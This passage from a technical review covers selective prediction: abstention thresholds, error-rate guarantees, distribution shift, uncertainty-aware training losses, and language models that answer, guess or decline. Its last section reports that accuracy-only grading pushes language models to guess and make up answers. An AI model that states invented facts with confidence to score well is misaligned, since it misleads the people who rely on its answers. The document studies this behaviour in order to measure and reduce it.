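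Some corrections also damage the ranking. Histogram binning gives every prediction in a group the same score, and Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for this reason. With the two groups above, the ten predictions would have only two distinct scores, .83 and .50, so the model could answer only six cases or all ten. Temperature scaling is safer, though it can change the order slightly when there are three or more classes. The two images from the first section have class probabilities (.60, .39, .01) and (.55, .23, .22). Dividing the raw outputs by 0.5, a correction for an underconfident model, changes the highest probabilities to .70 and .75, so the second image moves ahead of the first.

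Better calibration can therefore accompany worse ranking, as it did for the single network in the cervical-cell study. The same happened when Gogulapati added a measure of distance from typical training images to a score built from confidence and entropy. Calibration error fell from .026 to .019, but AUROC also fell, from .92 to .88. The calibration difference is small enough to be chance, but the drop in AUROC is too large for that, at least for this one network.

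### Sampling error in the cells

Even with a sensible threshold, a small test set gives only a rough idea of the four cells. The chest X-ray ensemble flagged five of its six errors, a sensitivity of 83%. The exact 95% interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, runs from 36% to 99.6%. At the lower end, a method would have a 2.5% chance of catching at least five of six errors, and at the upper end a 2.5% chance of catching no more than five. (The range of 42% to 96% given earlier is narrower because it assumes that all sensitivities were equally likely beforehand.)

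The error rate among confident answers is also uncertain. The ensemble made one error in 98 confident answers, or 1%, but the exact interval runs from 0.03% to 5.6%. A hospital could make very different decisions if 1 in 18 confident answers were an unchecked mistake rather than 1 in 100. UAcc looks more precise, with an interval of roughly 70% to 85%, because it uses all 131 images. This precision comes mostly from the correct predictions and is of little use for judging the errors.

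A table with no confident errors also leaves room for doubt. If the true error rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ accepted cases is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$r = 1 - .05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 100 accepted cases and no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 accepted cases with no errors. At the threshold of .96, the example has only two accepted cases and no errors, so the true error rate could be as high as 78%.

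The formula assumes that the user fixed the threshold before seeing the results. In the cervical-cell study, the ensemble made no errors on its most confident 72.8% of images, about 667 cases, so $3/n$ would give an upper limit of 0.45%. But that cutoff falls just before the first error, so the error-free result is partly due to luck and the real limit is higher.

The same luck affects anyone who lowers a threshold until the observed error rate just meets a target. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how often such thresholds exceed the target on new data. They generated artificial scores, chose the most permissive threshold with at most 5% observed errors on 200 labelled cases, and checked it on 5,000 new ones. Over 100 repetitions, the new error rate exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. A failure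 rate near one half is unsurprising, because an estimate that exactly meets the target is about as likely to be too low as too high. Picking the most favourable of many thresholds raises the failure rate further.

### Selection with a guaranteed error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv addressed this problem with a procedure called selection with guaranteed risk (SGR). The user supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, $m$ labelled cases, a maximum error rate $r^*$ and a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee may fail. The procedure then works as follows:

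1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence and try a threshold in the middle of the list.
2. Count the accepted cases, $n$, and the errors among them, $k$.
3. Find the upper bound $b$ on the true error rate, as described below.
4. If $b$ is below $r^*$, lower the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise, raise it.
5. Halve the remaining range and repeat, for about $\log_2 m$ steps in total.

The bound is the solution of

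$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 m \rceil}.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors if the true error rate is $b$. When $k = 0$ and the right side is .05, the equation gives the $3/n$ rule. Each step could give a misleading result, so the procedure divides $\delta$ among the steps, and 5,000 cases require 13 steps.

Geifman and El-Yaniv set $\delta$ to .001, chose thresholds on half of each held-out set and tested them on the other half. On ImageNet they used both top-1 correctness, which requires the right class to rank first, and top-5 correctness, which requires it to rank among the first five.

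| Data and network | Maximum error rate | Coverage on test half | Error rate on test half |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet top-1, ResNet-50 | 2% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet top-5, ResNet-50 | 2% | 59.4% | 1.9% |

Every test error rate met its target, but the published bounds look too tight for the stated $\delta$. At a 1% target on CIFAR-10, the network accepted 78.2% of about 5,000 images (3,911) and misclassified 0.79% of those (31). For these counts, the formula gives a bound of about 1.5%, but the published bound is 0.99%. A bound of 0.99% would hold with only about 88% confidence, even for a single threshold fixed in advance. The method can still be sound, but these coverages are probably higher than it can achieve while guaranteeing the target error rates at 99.9%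 confidence.

The proof also has a gap because it treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although the search chooses later thresholds based on earlier results. Zhou and Wang avoid this by dividing $\delta$ among all possible thresholds, which is safer but needs more data. With 5,000 cases and the same $\delta$, certifying a 1% error rate would take at least 1,535 accepted cases without an error, compared with 943 when $\delta$ is divided among 13 steps.

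Gogulapati's results show how far below the allowed maximum a strict guarantee normally keeps the error rate. He divided a failure probability of 5% among 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. With the maximum error rate set at 5%, the procedure accepted 846 of 1,000 labelled images, of which 15 were misclassified, giving an upper bound of 4.0% on the error rate. On the test images, coverage was 84.8% and the error rate was 2.1%. Coverage fell to 80.6% with 500 labelled images and to 70.8% with 250. The classifier was the same each time, so the drop was due entirely to having fewer labels.

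Separate guarantees for each class would have exposed the melanoma problem, but they require many more labels. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many accepted cases a system needs for an 80% chance of certifying an error rate of at most 10%. If the true rate is 5%, one group needs 179 cases, and fifty groups need 450 each. If the true rate is 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407. A true rate close to the limit therefore increases the number of cases needed per group far more than having many groups does.

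*When should we trust the annotation?* applied SGR to identifying molecules from mass spectra. An ensemble of five networks ranked up to 256 candidate molecules for each spectrum. The study used half of 17,556 test spectra to set the threshold and the other half to check it, again with $\delta$ at .001. The observed error rates stayed below the target at every setting.

The guarantee was more useful for some tasks than others. The correct molecule was among the ensemble's top 20 candidates for 47.6% of spectra, an error rate of 52.4%. With the maximum error rate set at 50%, the system could keep up to 87% of the spectra, but that error rate is only slightly lower than the rate from accepting everything. The ensemble's first choice was right for just 13.1% of spectra, and SGR could accept very few spectra at a guaranteed error rate. Setting a threshold cannot make a weak model both reliable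 and widely applicable. The guarantee may also be somewhat optimistic, because the formula assumes all cases are independent, while the test set has about six spectra per molecule.

### When the data change

All of these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on laser-based object detection, points out that the guarantees hold only on average over the calibration data. For example, a threshold can meet its limit overall but miss it badly in fog, and the failure shows up in the overall figure when fog becomes more common.

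Zhou and Wang tested this on six artificial groups of cases that differed in difficulty and in how common errors were. In one set of trials, they mixed all six groups in both the calibration and test data. In another, they chose the threshold on three groups and tested it on the other three. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the error rate exceeded its limit. With the exact bounds used here, this should happen in at most 10% of trials.

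| Maximum error rate | Same groups | New groups | New groups, strictest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |

The bounds that worked on familiar groups failed far too often on new ones at the two higher limits. For the last column, Zhou and Wang computed a threshold for each calibration group and used the strictest. This made failures less frequent, but at a limit of 10% it also reduced coverage from 62% to 2%. The method has no formal guarantee, since a new group may be harder than any in the calibration data.

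Results on real data were more mixed. For a detector of AI-generated images, Zhou and Wang set the threshold using four image generators and tested it on three others. At a limit of 20%, failures rose from 0% to 6% of trials, still within the allowance. In a further 100 trials, the result depended almost entirely on which generators were new. The threshold never failed when the test set had at most one of the three hardest generators, failed in 21% of trials with two, and failed every time with all three. In a test on faulty machine sounds, with a limit of 40%, the threshold failed in 63% of the trials where valves were among the unfamiliar machines and in none of the others. An average failure rate over such trials is little help to someone who has to deal with the hard group.

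A change in the mix of cases can have the same effect even when no group is new. Suppose a system answers 90% of ordinary requests and gets 3% of those answers wrong. It also answers 40% of out-of-scope requests and gets all of those wrong. If 6% of requests are out of scope, the error rate among its answers is 5.7%. If that share rises to 30%, the error rate rises to 18.5%, although the system treats each kind of request as before.

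Priye and colleagues observed this on CLINC, a collection of requests to a digital assistant. Out-of-scope requests made up about 6% of the original data. When they raised the share to 30%, only 75.3% of the answers given under the old threshold were correct, against a default target of 90%. Reweighting the calibration data to match the new mix raised accuracy to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. The correction also required the exact new proportions. With estimated proportions, the system answered more requests but less accurately.

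Reweighting can't help when the inputs look the same but their correct answers have changed, and only new labels reveal the problem. When the change was mild, recalibrating on new labels brought accuracy back to 91.3% but cut coverage by about half. When the change was twice as large, the recalibrated system abstained on every input.

The confidence ranking may also get worse, and changing the threshold cannot fix that. Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap to an ideal classifier widened as they corrupted CIFAR-10 images more severely, and was also larger on tissue images from a different hospital. Resetting the threshold can still lower the error rate, but only by rejecting more correct answers than before.

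Monitoring is at best a partial remedy. In experiments by Priye and colleagues, checking 2,000 cases detected a small change in the correct answers only 11.3% of the time. A system could therefore answer thousands of requests at the higher error rate before anyone noticed.

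## Training models on the four cells

Unlike moving the threshold, training can improve a model's confidence ranking, and several groups have built the four cells into training. Users would want the trained model to make fewer confident errors, but a better score on the table doesn't guarantee that.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight in the direction that lowers it. The four counts can't be used directly as the loss. In the ten-prediction example, raising the confidence of the correct prediction from .70 to .71 leaves it flagged and the table unchanged, so the gradient is zero. At .75 the counts change abruptly by a whole unit, so the gradient is undefined.

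### Smooth stand-ins for the counts

*Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization* (Krishnan and Tickoo, 2020) replaces each count of 1 with a smoothly varying number between 0 and 1. Let $p$ be the highest class probability and $u$ the entropy. $\tanh$ maps the entropy to the range from 0 to 1.

| Cell | Contribution of one prediction |
|---|---|
| TC | $p\,(1-\tanh u)$ |
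| FU | $p\,\tanh u$ |
| TU | $(1-p)\,\tanh u$ |
| FC | $(1-p)\,(1-\tanh u)$ |

The accuracy versus uncertainty calibration (AvUC) loss is the negative logarithm of uncertainty accuracy (UAcc), computed from these soft counts:

$$L_{\text{AvUC}} = -\log\frac{TC + TU}{TC + TU + FU + FC} = \log\left(1 + \frac{FU + FC}{TC + TU}\right)$$

A threshold still decides which cell a prediction belongs to. Krishnan and Tickoo train without the AvUC loss for the first few passes through the data, then set the threshold midway between the average entropy of correct predictions and the average entropy of wrong ones. After that, they add the AvUC loss, multiplied by 3, to the ordinary training loss.

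Four of the ten predictions make a convenient batch if they come from a two-class problem. The midway rule gives an entropy threshold of .38.

| Prediction | Entropy | tanh of entropy | Cell | Soft count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, .99 | .056 | .056 | TC | .935 |
| Right, .70 | .611 | .545 | FU | .381 |
| Wrong, .60 | .673 | .587 | TU | .235 |
| Wrong, .95 | .199 | .196 | FC | .040 |

The loss is log(1 + .421/1.170) = .31. With whole counts it would be log 2 = .69.

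In the last row, the confident error has about a tenth of the weight of the flagged correct answer, because its soft count contains the factor $1-p$. If the network's confidence in this error rose to .99, the soft count would shrink to .009 and the loss would fall to .29. If its confidence dropped to .90, the loss would rise to .33. So the AvUC loss on its own pushes the network to become more confident in this error. The loss would fall if the error crossed the threshold and became a flagged error, but the gradient doesn't reflect that jump.

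Krishnan and Tickoo justify the formula by assuming that $p$ approaches 0 for wrong predictions. But $p$ is the highest class probability, so it is close to 1 in the worst errors.

The ordinary training loss, which is mainly cross-entropy (another name for the logarithmic loss), prevents this from doing much harm. When confidence in the wrong class rises from .95 to .99, the average cross-entropy of the batch rises by .40, while three times the AvUC loss falls by only .06. Any reduction in confident errors must come from cross-entropy or from the effect of the other three cells on the network.

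### Results on corrupted images

Krishnan and Tickoo tested the loss mainly on Bayesian networks, which learn a range for every weight instead of a single value. For each prediction, they averaged over 128 random draws from these ranges. They trained on clean photographs from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, then tested on copies with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths. The figures below are averages over all 16 kinds of corruption at the greatest strength. Lower is better for both the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score.

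| Network | ImageNet ECE | ImageNet Brier | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | .194 | .964 | .315 | .785 |
| Ensemble | .088 | .888 | .161 | .639 |
| Bayesian | .119 | .922 | .239 | .702 |
| Bayesian, rescaled using AvUC | .080 | .914 | .159 | .657 |
| Bayesian, trained with AvUC | .054 | .900 | .137 | .646 |

Training with AvUC gave the lowest calibration error, but the ensemble kept a slightly better Brier score, which also reflects accuracy.

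For the fourth row, Krishnan and Tickoo left the trained network unchanged and used the AvUC loss only to choose a constant for temperature scaling. This achieved 60% of the reduction in calibration error on ImageNet and 79% on CIFAR-10. One constant hardly changes the order of the predictions, so much of the improvement could be achieved by making the network less confident overall.

AvUC training also changed how some images ranked by uncertainty. Krishnan and Tickoo measured how well entropy separated heavily blurred CIFAR-10 images from clean ones. The AUROC was .859 for the plain Bayesian network, .812 after rescaling and .955 after AvUC training. A uniform rise in uncertainty would have left the AUROC unchanged. But detecting blurred images is different from detecting errors, since a network can classify a blurred image correctly and a clean one wrongly.

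### Giving the errors more weight

The AvUC loss inherits UAcc's dependence on accuracy, so the many correct answers swamp the few errors. A rebalanced version divides each undesired cell by the total of its own row:

$$L_{\text{balanced}} = \log\left(1 + \frac{FU}{TC + FU} + \frac{FC}{TU + FC}\right)$$

The two fractions are the share of correct answers that the model flagged and the share of errors it did not flag. The whole counts for the chest X-ray ensemble (TC = 97, FU = 28, TU = 5, FC = 1) show the difference.

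| Loss | Ensemble's own flags | No flags |
|---|---|---|
| AvUC | .25 | .05 |
| Rebalanced | .33 | .69 |

Like UAcc, the original loss ranks flagging nothing above the ensemble's flags here, while the rebalanced loss reverses that ranking. With the rebalanced loss, an unflagged error adds 1/6 to the sum inside the logarithm and an unneeded flag adds 1/125, so the error counts about 21 times as much. Chow's scheme would give the same weighting at an abstention cost of 6/131, the ensemble's error rate. In general, the rebalanced loss implies an abstention cost equal to the error rate, whatever a referral really costs.

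Rebalancing does not fix the problem with the soft counts. In the batch of four, the rebalanced loss still falls from .36 to .28 when the confident error goes from .95 to .99 confidence. The second fraction is also undefined when a batch contains no errors, which is true of more than half of random batches of 64 if the network gets 99% of its training examples right.

### Separate losses for right and wrong answers

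Another solution is to choose the batches so that they always contain errors, as Mendes, Romano and Garlan do in *Error-Driven Uncertainty Aware Training* (2024). Their method, EUAT, starts from a network already trained with cross-entropy and repeats these steps:

1. Sort the training examples into those the network gets right and those it gets wrong.
2. Draw a random sample of the right ones, equal in number to the wrong ones.
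3. Build batches that are half right and half wrong.
4. For right predictions, minimise cross-entropy plus entropy. For wrong ones, minimise cross-entropy minus entropy.
5. After a full pass, sort the examples again, because the network has changed.

EUAT uses no soft counts and needs no threshold during training. With two classes, both parts of its loss for a wrong prediction lower the prediction's confidence, so EUAT avoids AvUC's push in the wrong direction. The two parts eventually conflict, because cross-entropy is lowest when the true class has all the probability, while entropy is highest when the classes share it equally.

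Mendes and colleagues compared EUAT with six other methods on four image datasets, using six measures. EUAT was best or tied for best in 16 of the 24 comparisons. The table compares EUAT with whichever other method had the highest UAcc. The uAUC is the area under a curve based on the uncertainty confusion matrix, and CALS is a training loss that adapts its penalties during training.

| Dataset | Method | UAcc | uAUC | ECE | Error rate |
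|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | EUAT | .804 | .878 | .223 | .439 |
| ImageNet | Cross-entropy plus entropy | .755 | .786 | .382 | .524 |
| CIFAR-100 | EUAT | .858 | .891 | .162 | .273 |
| CIFAR-100 | CALS | .813 | .831 | .114 | .264 |
| CIFAR-10 | EUAT | .914 | .921 | .018 | .099 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble of five | .919 | .840 | .039 | .087 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | EUAT | .960 | .927 | .011 | .047 |
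| SVHN (house numbers) | CALS | .963 | .867 | .011 | .041 |

The competing methods matched or slightly exceeded EUAT's UAcc on the two easier datasets, and they made fewer errors than EUAT on every dataset except ImageNet. Mendes and colleagues suggest that EUAT gains most where the network makes many mistakes, because there are then more misclassified examples to train on.

Compared with ordinary cross-entropy training, EUAT raised the uAUC by between .055 and .117, which is better evidence of improved separation than any improvement in calibration error. The error rate barely changed on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so the gain there is unlikely to come from a different set of errors. The ImageNet result is less clear, because UAcc rose by 5.5 points over ordinary training but accuracy rose by 7.4, and the network still misclassified 44% of the images. Fully trained networks of this type misclassify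 only about a quarter, so part of the benefit may have come from further training.

On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, EUAT and the ensemble had almost the same UAcc (.754 and .753), but EUAT had a higher uAUC (.796 against .734). The study didn't compare EUAT with AvUC, so it doesn't show which of the two losses works better.

### A target for every level of confidence

Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, object that the AvUC loss sorts predictions into cells without measuring how far each one is from where it should be. They argue that two confident errors count equally even if one is barely above the threshold and the other is extremely confident. This is true of whole counts, but the soft counts give less weight to the more confident error.

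Their remedy begins with the fact that confidence limits entropy without fixing it. With three classes and a confidence of .6, the entropy is .67 if one other class has all the remaining probability and .95 if the other two share it equally. For $K$ classes, the limits are

$$U_{\min} = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p), \qquad U_{\max} = U_{\min} + (1-p)\log(K-1).$$

Xu and colleagues set a target at the lower limit for confidences above .9 and at the upper limit for the rest. Each prediction then has a distance to correct:

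- a confident correct answer, the distance from its entropy to the lower limit
- an unconfident correct answer, the distance from its confidence up to .9
- a confident error, the distance from its confidence down to .9
- an unconfident error, the distance from its entropy to the upper limit.

They rescale each distance $d$ to between 0 and 1 and add $-\log(1-d)$ to the loss. If the rescaling divides by the largest possible distance, an error at .99 has a penalty of 2.3 and one at .91 a penalty of .1, so the push is now in the right direction. (With two classes the limits coincide, and only the two distances in confidence remain.)

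The main test used 8,483 chest X-rays in three classes: COVID-19, other pneumonia and no findings. The last column is the average entropy of wrong predictions minus the average entropy of right ones.

| Network | Accuracy | UAcc | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 95% | .43 | .26 |
| Dropout | 93% | .63 | .34 |
| Bayesian with AvUC | 84% | .59 | .32 |
| Bayesian with boundary loss | 97% | .90 | .45 |

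The boundary loss did best on all three measures, and AvUC lowered the network's accuracy by 11 points. Krishnan and Tickoo saw no such drop in their tests, and Xu and colleagues used a single random seed, so the AvUC result may reflect poor tuning.

We can infer very little about confident errors from the large rise in UAcc. The plain Bayesian network was right 95% of the time but had a UAcc of .43, so it must have flagged at least 52% of all images even though it classified them correctly. With the boundary loss, only about 3% of predictions were wrong, so flagged errors can account for at most 3 of the 47 points gained. The rest came from correct answers that the network no longer flagged. Flagging fewer correct answers would save a radiologist a great deal of work, but it doesn't catch mistakes. The strongest evidence of fewer confident errors is the accuracy, because a network that makes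 about 250 errors can't make more than about 250 confident ones.

On diabetic retinopathy, with a training set balanced across the five grades of disease, the boundary loss raised UAcc from .61 to .79 and left accuracy at 82%. But it also made the network more certain when it was wrong. Average entropy fell from .46 to .16 for right answers and from 1.01 to .56 for wrong ones, so the gap between them narrowed from .55 to .40. The gap narrowed in all four versions of the training data.

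Xu and colleagues regard the gap as unreliable for this dataset because the dataset is small and unbalanced. Their doubt is reasonable, since the gap also depends on the scale of the entropies. Wrong answers went from 2.2 to 3.5 times as uncertain as right ones. A higher UAcc cannot show whether the ranking by uncertainty improved, but an AUROC for detecting errors would have.

### Tests on heart scans

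Researchers who had not proposed AvUC tested it in two comparisons on heart scans. In *Uncertainty aware training to improve deep learning model calibration*, Dawood, Chen and colleagues (2023) predicted which patients would respond to cardiac resynchronisation (a pacemaker treatment) and diagnosed coronary artery disease. In *Improving Deep Learning Model Calibration for Cardiac Applications using Deterministic Uncertainty Networks*, Dawood, Ruijsink and colleagues (2024) detected faulty images and sorted hearts into five diagnostic groups.

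Both studies report overconfidence error. It resembles expected calibration error but counts only the groups of predictions in which confidence exceeds accuracy, and it multiplies the gap between the two by the confidence. Balanced accuracy gives each class equal weight. Each entry shows the result with ordinary training, then with AvUC.

| Task | Balanced accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence error |
|---|---|---|---|
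| Response to treatment | 68.8% → 70.2% | .22 → .18 | .007 → .003 |
| Coronary artery disease | 70.0% → 67.3% | .52 → .50 | .19 → .21 |
| Faulty images | 65% → 69% | .31 → .26 | .28 → .23 |
| Five diagnostic groups | 74% → 81% | .18 → .14 | .08 → .11 |

The expected calibration error fell on all four tasks, but the overconfidence error rose on two of them. On those two, calibration probably improved for predictions that had been too hesitant, while overconfident ones got slightly worse. The rise for coronary disease is no larger than the variation between runs. Variation between the ten training runs doesn't explain the larger rise for the five diagnostic groups, though the test set contained only 50 patients. The first task is the least informative because it has only 73 patients in all.

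An ensemble did better without any special loss. Dawood and colleagues averaged the ten ordinary networks from their 2024 experiment, which reduced the overconfidence error to .13 for faulty images and .01 for the five groups. Balanced accuracy was within a point of AvUC's on both tasks. Ten networks take more computation to run than one, but a hospital mainly concerned about confident errors would have reason to use them.

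### When the training target is also the score

When a model is trained on a smooth version of UAcc, a higher UAcc afterwards shows that the optimisation worked, but not that the model has become safer, because the score can rise through correct answers alone.

Xu and colleagues, for example, apply a correction after training. It sharpens the predictions already classed as certain and softens the others, using two constants that minimise the distance from their target curve. On the chest X-rays, this distance fell from 1.44% to .79%, while UAcc stayed at .90 and the expected calibration error rose from .56% to 1.00%. They expected the measures to diverge because the correction has a different goal. But it sorts predictions by the network's own confidence and entropy, so it sharpens confident errors along with confident correct answers.

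Choosing among saved versions of a network can have a similar effect. Mendes and colleagues saved each network after every pass and, for each measure, picked the version that did best on separate validation data. They did this for every method, so the comparison is fair, but the figures in one row may describe different versions of a network, and a user can deploy only one of them.

Their test with two classes, cat or no cat, suggests that this happened. They reversed every flagged prediction, which corrects the flagged errors and makes the flagged correct answers wrong, so the new accuracy should equal UAcc. EUAT's results fit this, with a UAcc of .861 and an error rate of .139 after the reversal. The ensemble also had a UAcc of .861, so its error rate should be .139 too, but the published rate is .163. The ensemble and CALS have identical results after the reversal on all five measures,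 so a copying mistake is also possible. EUAT's apparent advantage in this test may therefore not be real.

Choosing a model by its validation score on a measure doesn't reliably improve that measure on test data either. In the coronary disease experiment, Dawood and colleagues chose networks once by validation accuracy and once by validation calibration error. For several methods, choosing by accuracy gave better calibration but lower accuracy on the test data than choosing by calibration error, though some of the differences were small.

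A fairer test would let each network answer the same share of cases and count its confident errors. None of the five papers tabulates that count. EUAT's higher uAUC suggests that it would do well on this test, but the evidence for AvUC is mixed.

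## Language models that answer, guess or decline

An image classifier always makes a prediction, even if the system then withholds it. When a language model replies "I don't know", there is no prediction to check, so flagged correct answers and flagged errors merge into one outcome, leaving three in total. In the ten-prediction example, with the threshold at .75, the three outcomes are as follows.

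| Outcome | Cells | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | TC | 5 |
| Wrong | FC | 1 |
| Declined | FU + TU | 4 |

Coverage (6/10), selective risk (1/6) and the total loss for a known penalty can be calculated from these three counts alone. The other ratios also depend on how many of the four withheld answers were right, which is unknown. Uncertainty sensitivity (USen) could range from 0, if all four were right, to 4/5, if all were wrong. Uncertainty accuracy (UAcc) could range from .5 to .9.

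When a model declines a question outright, evaluators can't tell whether it would have answered correctly. In Cacioli's test, DeepSeek-R1 had to answer each question before choosing whether to withdraw its answer, so Cacioli could see that nearly all the withdrawn answers were correct. If the model had declined those questions outright, it would have looked weak but cautious.

### Recovering the fourth cell

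One remedy is to ask every question twice and tell the model to guess the second time. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models this way on the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA.

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
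| GPT-5-mini | make a best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | make a best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Suppose GPT-5-mini stayed equally accurate on the questions it had been willing to answer. The 63.2% it declined would then split into about 5.8% that it could have answered correctly and 57.4% that it could not. USen and uncertainty specificity (USpe) would both be .73, and uncertainty precision (UPre) would be .91, so the model was usually right to decline. This estimate is rough, and the same arithmetic gives o4-mini a slightly negative number of flagged correct answers because its accuracy fell when it had to guess.

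Another remedy is to ask the model to state its confidence along with its answer, as Estienne and colleagues did on TriviaQA. These stated confidences can be far off. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, also collects them, and Kalai and colleagues report that most models had calibration errors above 70% on it at a time when none answered even 30% of the questions correctly.

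An answer's wording may also indicate the model's confidence. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions and recorded whether each answer contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might". If a hedge counts as a flag, the matrix again has all four cells. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | No hedge | Hedge |
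|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 579 | 72 |
| **Wrong** | 390 | 128 |

USen is only .25, so three quarters of the errors came without a hedge. The AUROC was .56, barely better than chance. (Some weak qualifiers, such as "likely", counted as no hedge.)

Repeated sampling estimates a model's confidence from how often its answers agree, not from the confidence it states. If a model gives the same answer in four out of five attempts, that answer's confidence score is 0.8. Kalai and colleagues used a minimal version, in which a model answers twice, compares its two answers and declines if they disagree. The shares of wrong and declined answers below are calculated from two scores they published for each model, so the shares may be off by about a percentage point.

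| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Errors among the new refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 77% |

The last column gives the UPre of the added refusals, and therefore how bad a refusal can be, relative to an error, before the check stops being worthwhile. For Gemini 3 Pro, this limit is about two thirds.

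Researchers with access to a model's internals can also compute a confidence score from them. Eusebi and colleagues traced how a model's internal state changes from layer to layer as it chooses an answer, and trained a simple classifier to predict errors from the shape of that path. On multiple-choice questions, the score had a lower AURC than the highest class probability in 41 of 45 combinations of model and dataset. The gains were largest where the class probability had done badly; for a small Llama model on MMLU, for example, AURC fell from .505 to .287. But the method needs thousands of labelled examples from the same dataset, which wouldn't be available when users ask arbitrary questions.

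### Questions that have no answer

A model may decline because it doesn't know the answer or because there is none. In the second case, forcing a guess reveals nothing, since every guess is wrong. Declining is then the correct answer, and a score that treats it as neutral undervalues it. In an example Kalai and colleagues give from a test of social bias, a Christian and a Muslim both run from the scene of a bombing. The question is who planted the bomb, and the correct option is that nobody can tell.

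Testing this ability requires a different table, which sorts questions by whether they have an answer and whether the model gave one. For *VisionTrap*, Saadat, Aziz and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,500 questions about impossible images, such as what a mechanical horse consumes. LLaVA 7B, a small open model, declined about 97% of them, the highest rate of the four models tested. It also declined about 97% of 1,000 ordinary questions about real photographs, so its refusals did not indicate which questions had answers.

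The wording of the prompt may explain much of this. When Saadat and colleagues offered four answer options and a fifth for declining, LLaVA almost never declined. The prompt without answer options still asked for an option number, and the only number it mentioned was 5, the code for declining. Some of the questions are also debatable. For example, "How does Zeus generate electricity?" counts as unanswerable, though a reader of Greek myths could give a reasonable reply.

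AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline, including questions with false premises, missing details and unknown answers. Its main score is recall, the share of these questions that the model declined. This is USen with "should not be answered" in place of "wrong". LLaVA's results show why recall alone is not enough. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at declining, on average.

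Missing details are a milder problem, because the user can supply them. Sadi and colleagues asked each question in a clear version and a version without the key detail. For example, they asked about Geronimo's tribe and about the tribe of "this chief".

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Declined or asked for details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 425 | 273 | 12 |
| Detail missing | 226 | 245 | 239 |

When a question was incomplete, the models asked for the missing detail about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. Selective risk rose from 39% to 52%. Of the 471 answers to these questions, only 27 mentioned an assumption or the missing context. Asking for the detail was the most useful response, but a three-outcome score gives it no more credit than a flat refusal.

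### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or for declining. In a 2025 OpenAI paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring is a major reason models keep making things up. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, a guess earns $p$ points on average and declining earns 0. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever $p$ is above zero, even for a stranger's birthday, where $p$ is about 1/365.

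"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies from 1 to 10. The instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains factual errors, so an invented answer could still score higher than declining. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, which makes the resulting models more likely to guess.

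The paper also explains why models have so many facts to guess. Suppose a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once. This share estimates how often a new birthday would be one the model has never seen, by a classic result in statistics. Under the paper's assumptions, a model trained only to predict text should therefore get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to decline such questions, but right-or-wrong scoring penalises declining.

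The incentive to guess follows from arithmetic, but its size in practice is less certain. Sadi and colleagues found the guessing expected from this incentive, though their experiment couldn't show what caused it.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy is to subtract $L$ points for each wrong answer and give 0 for declining. Answering then earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average, which is positive when

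$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

To make a model answer only when its probability of being right is above a target $t$, set the right-hand side equal to $t$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The penalty is 1 for a target of .5, 3 for .75 and 9 for .9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for .75, which the 2026 version corrects.)

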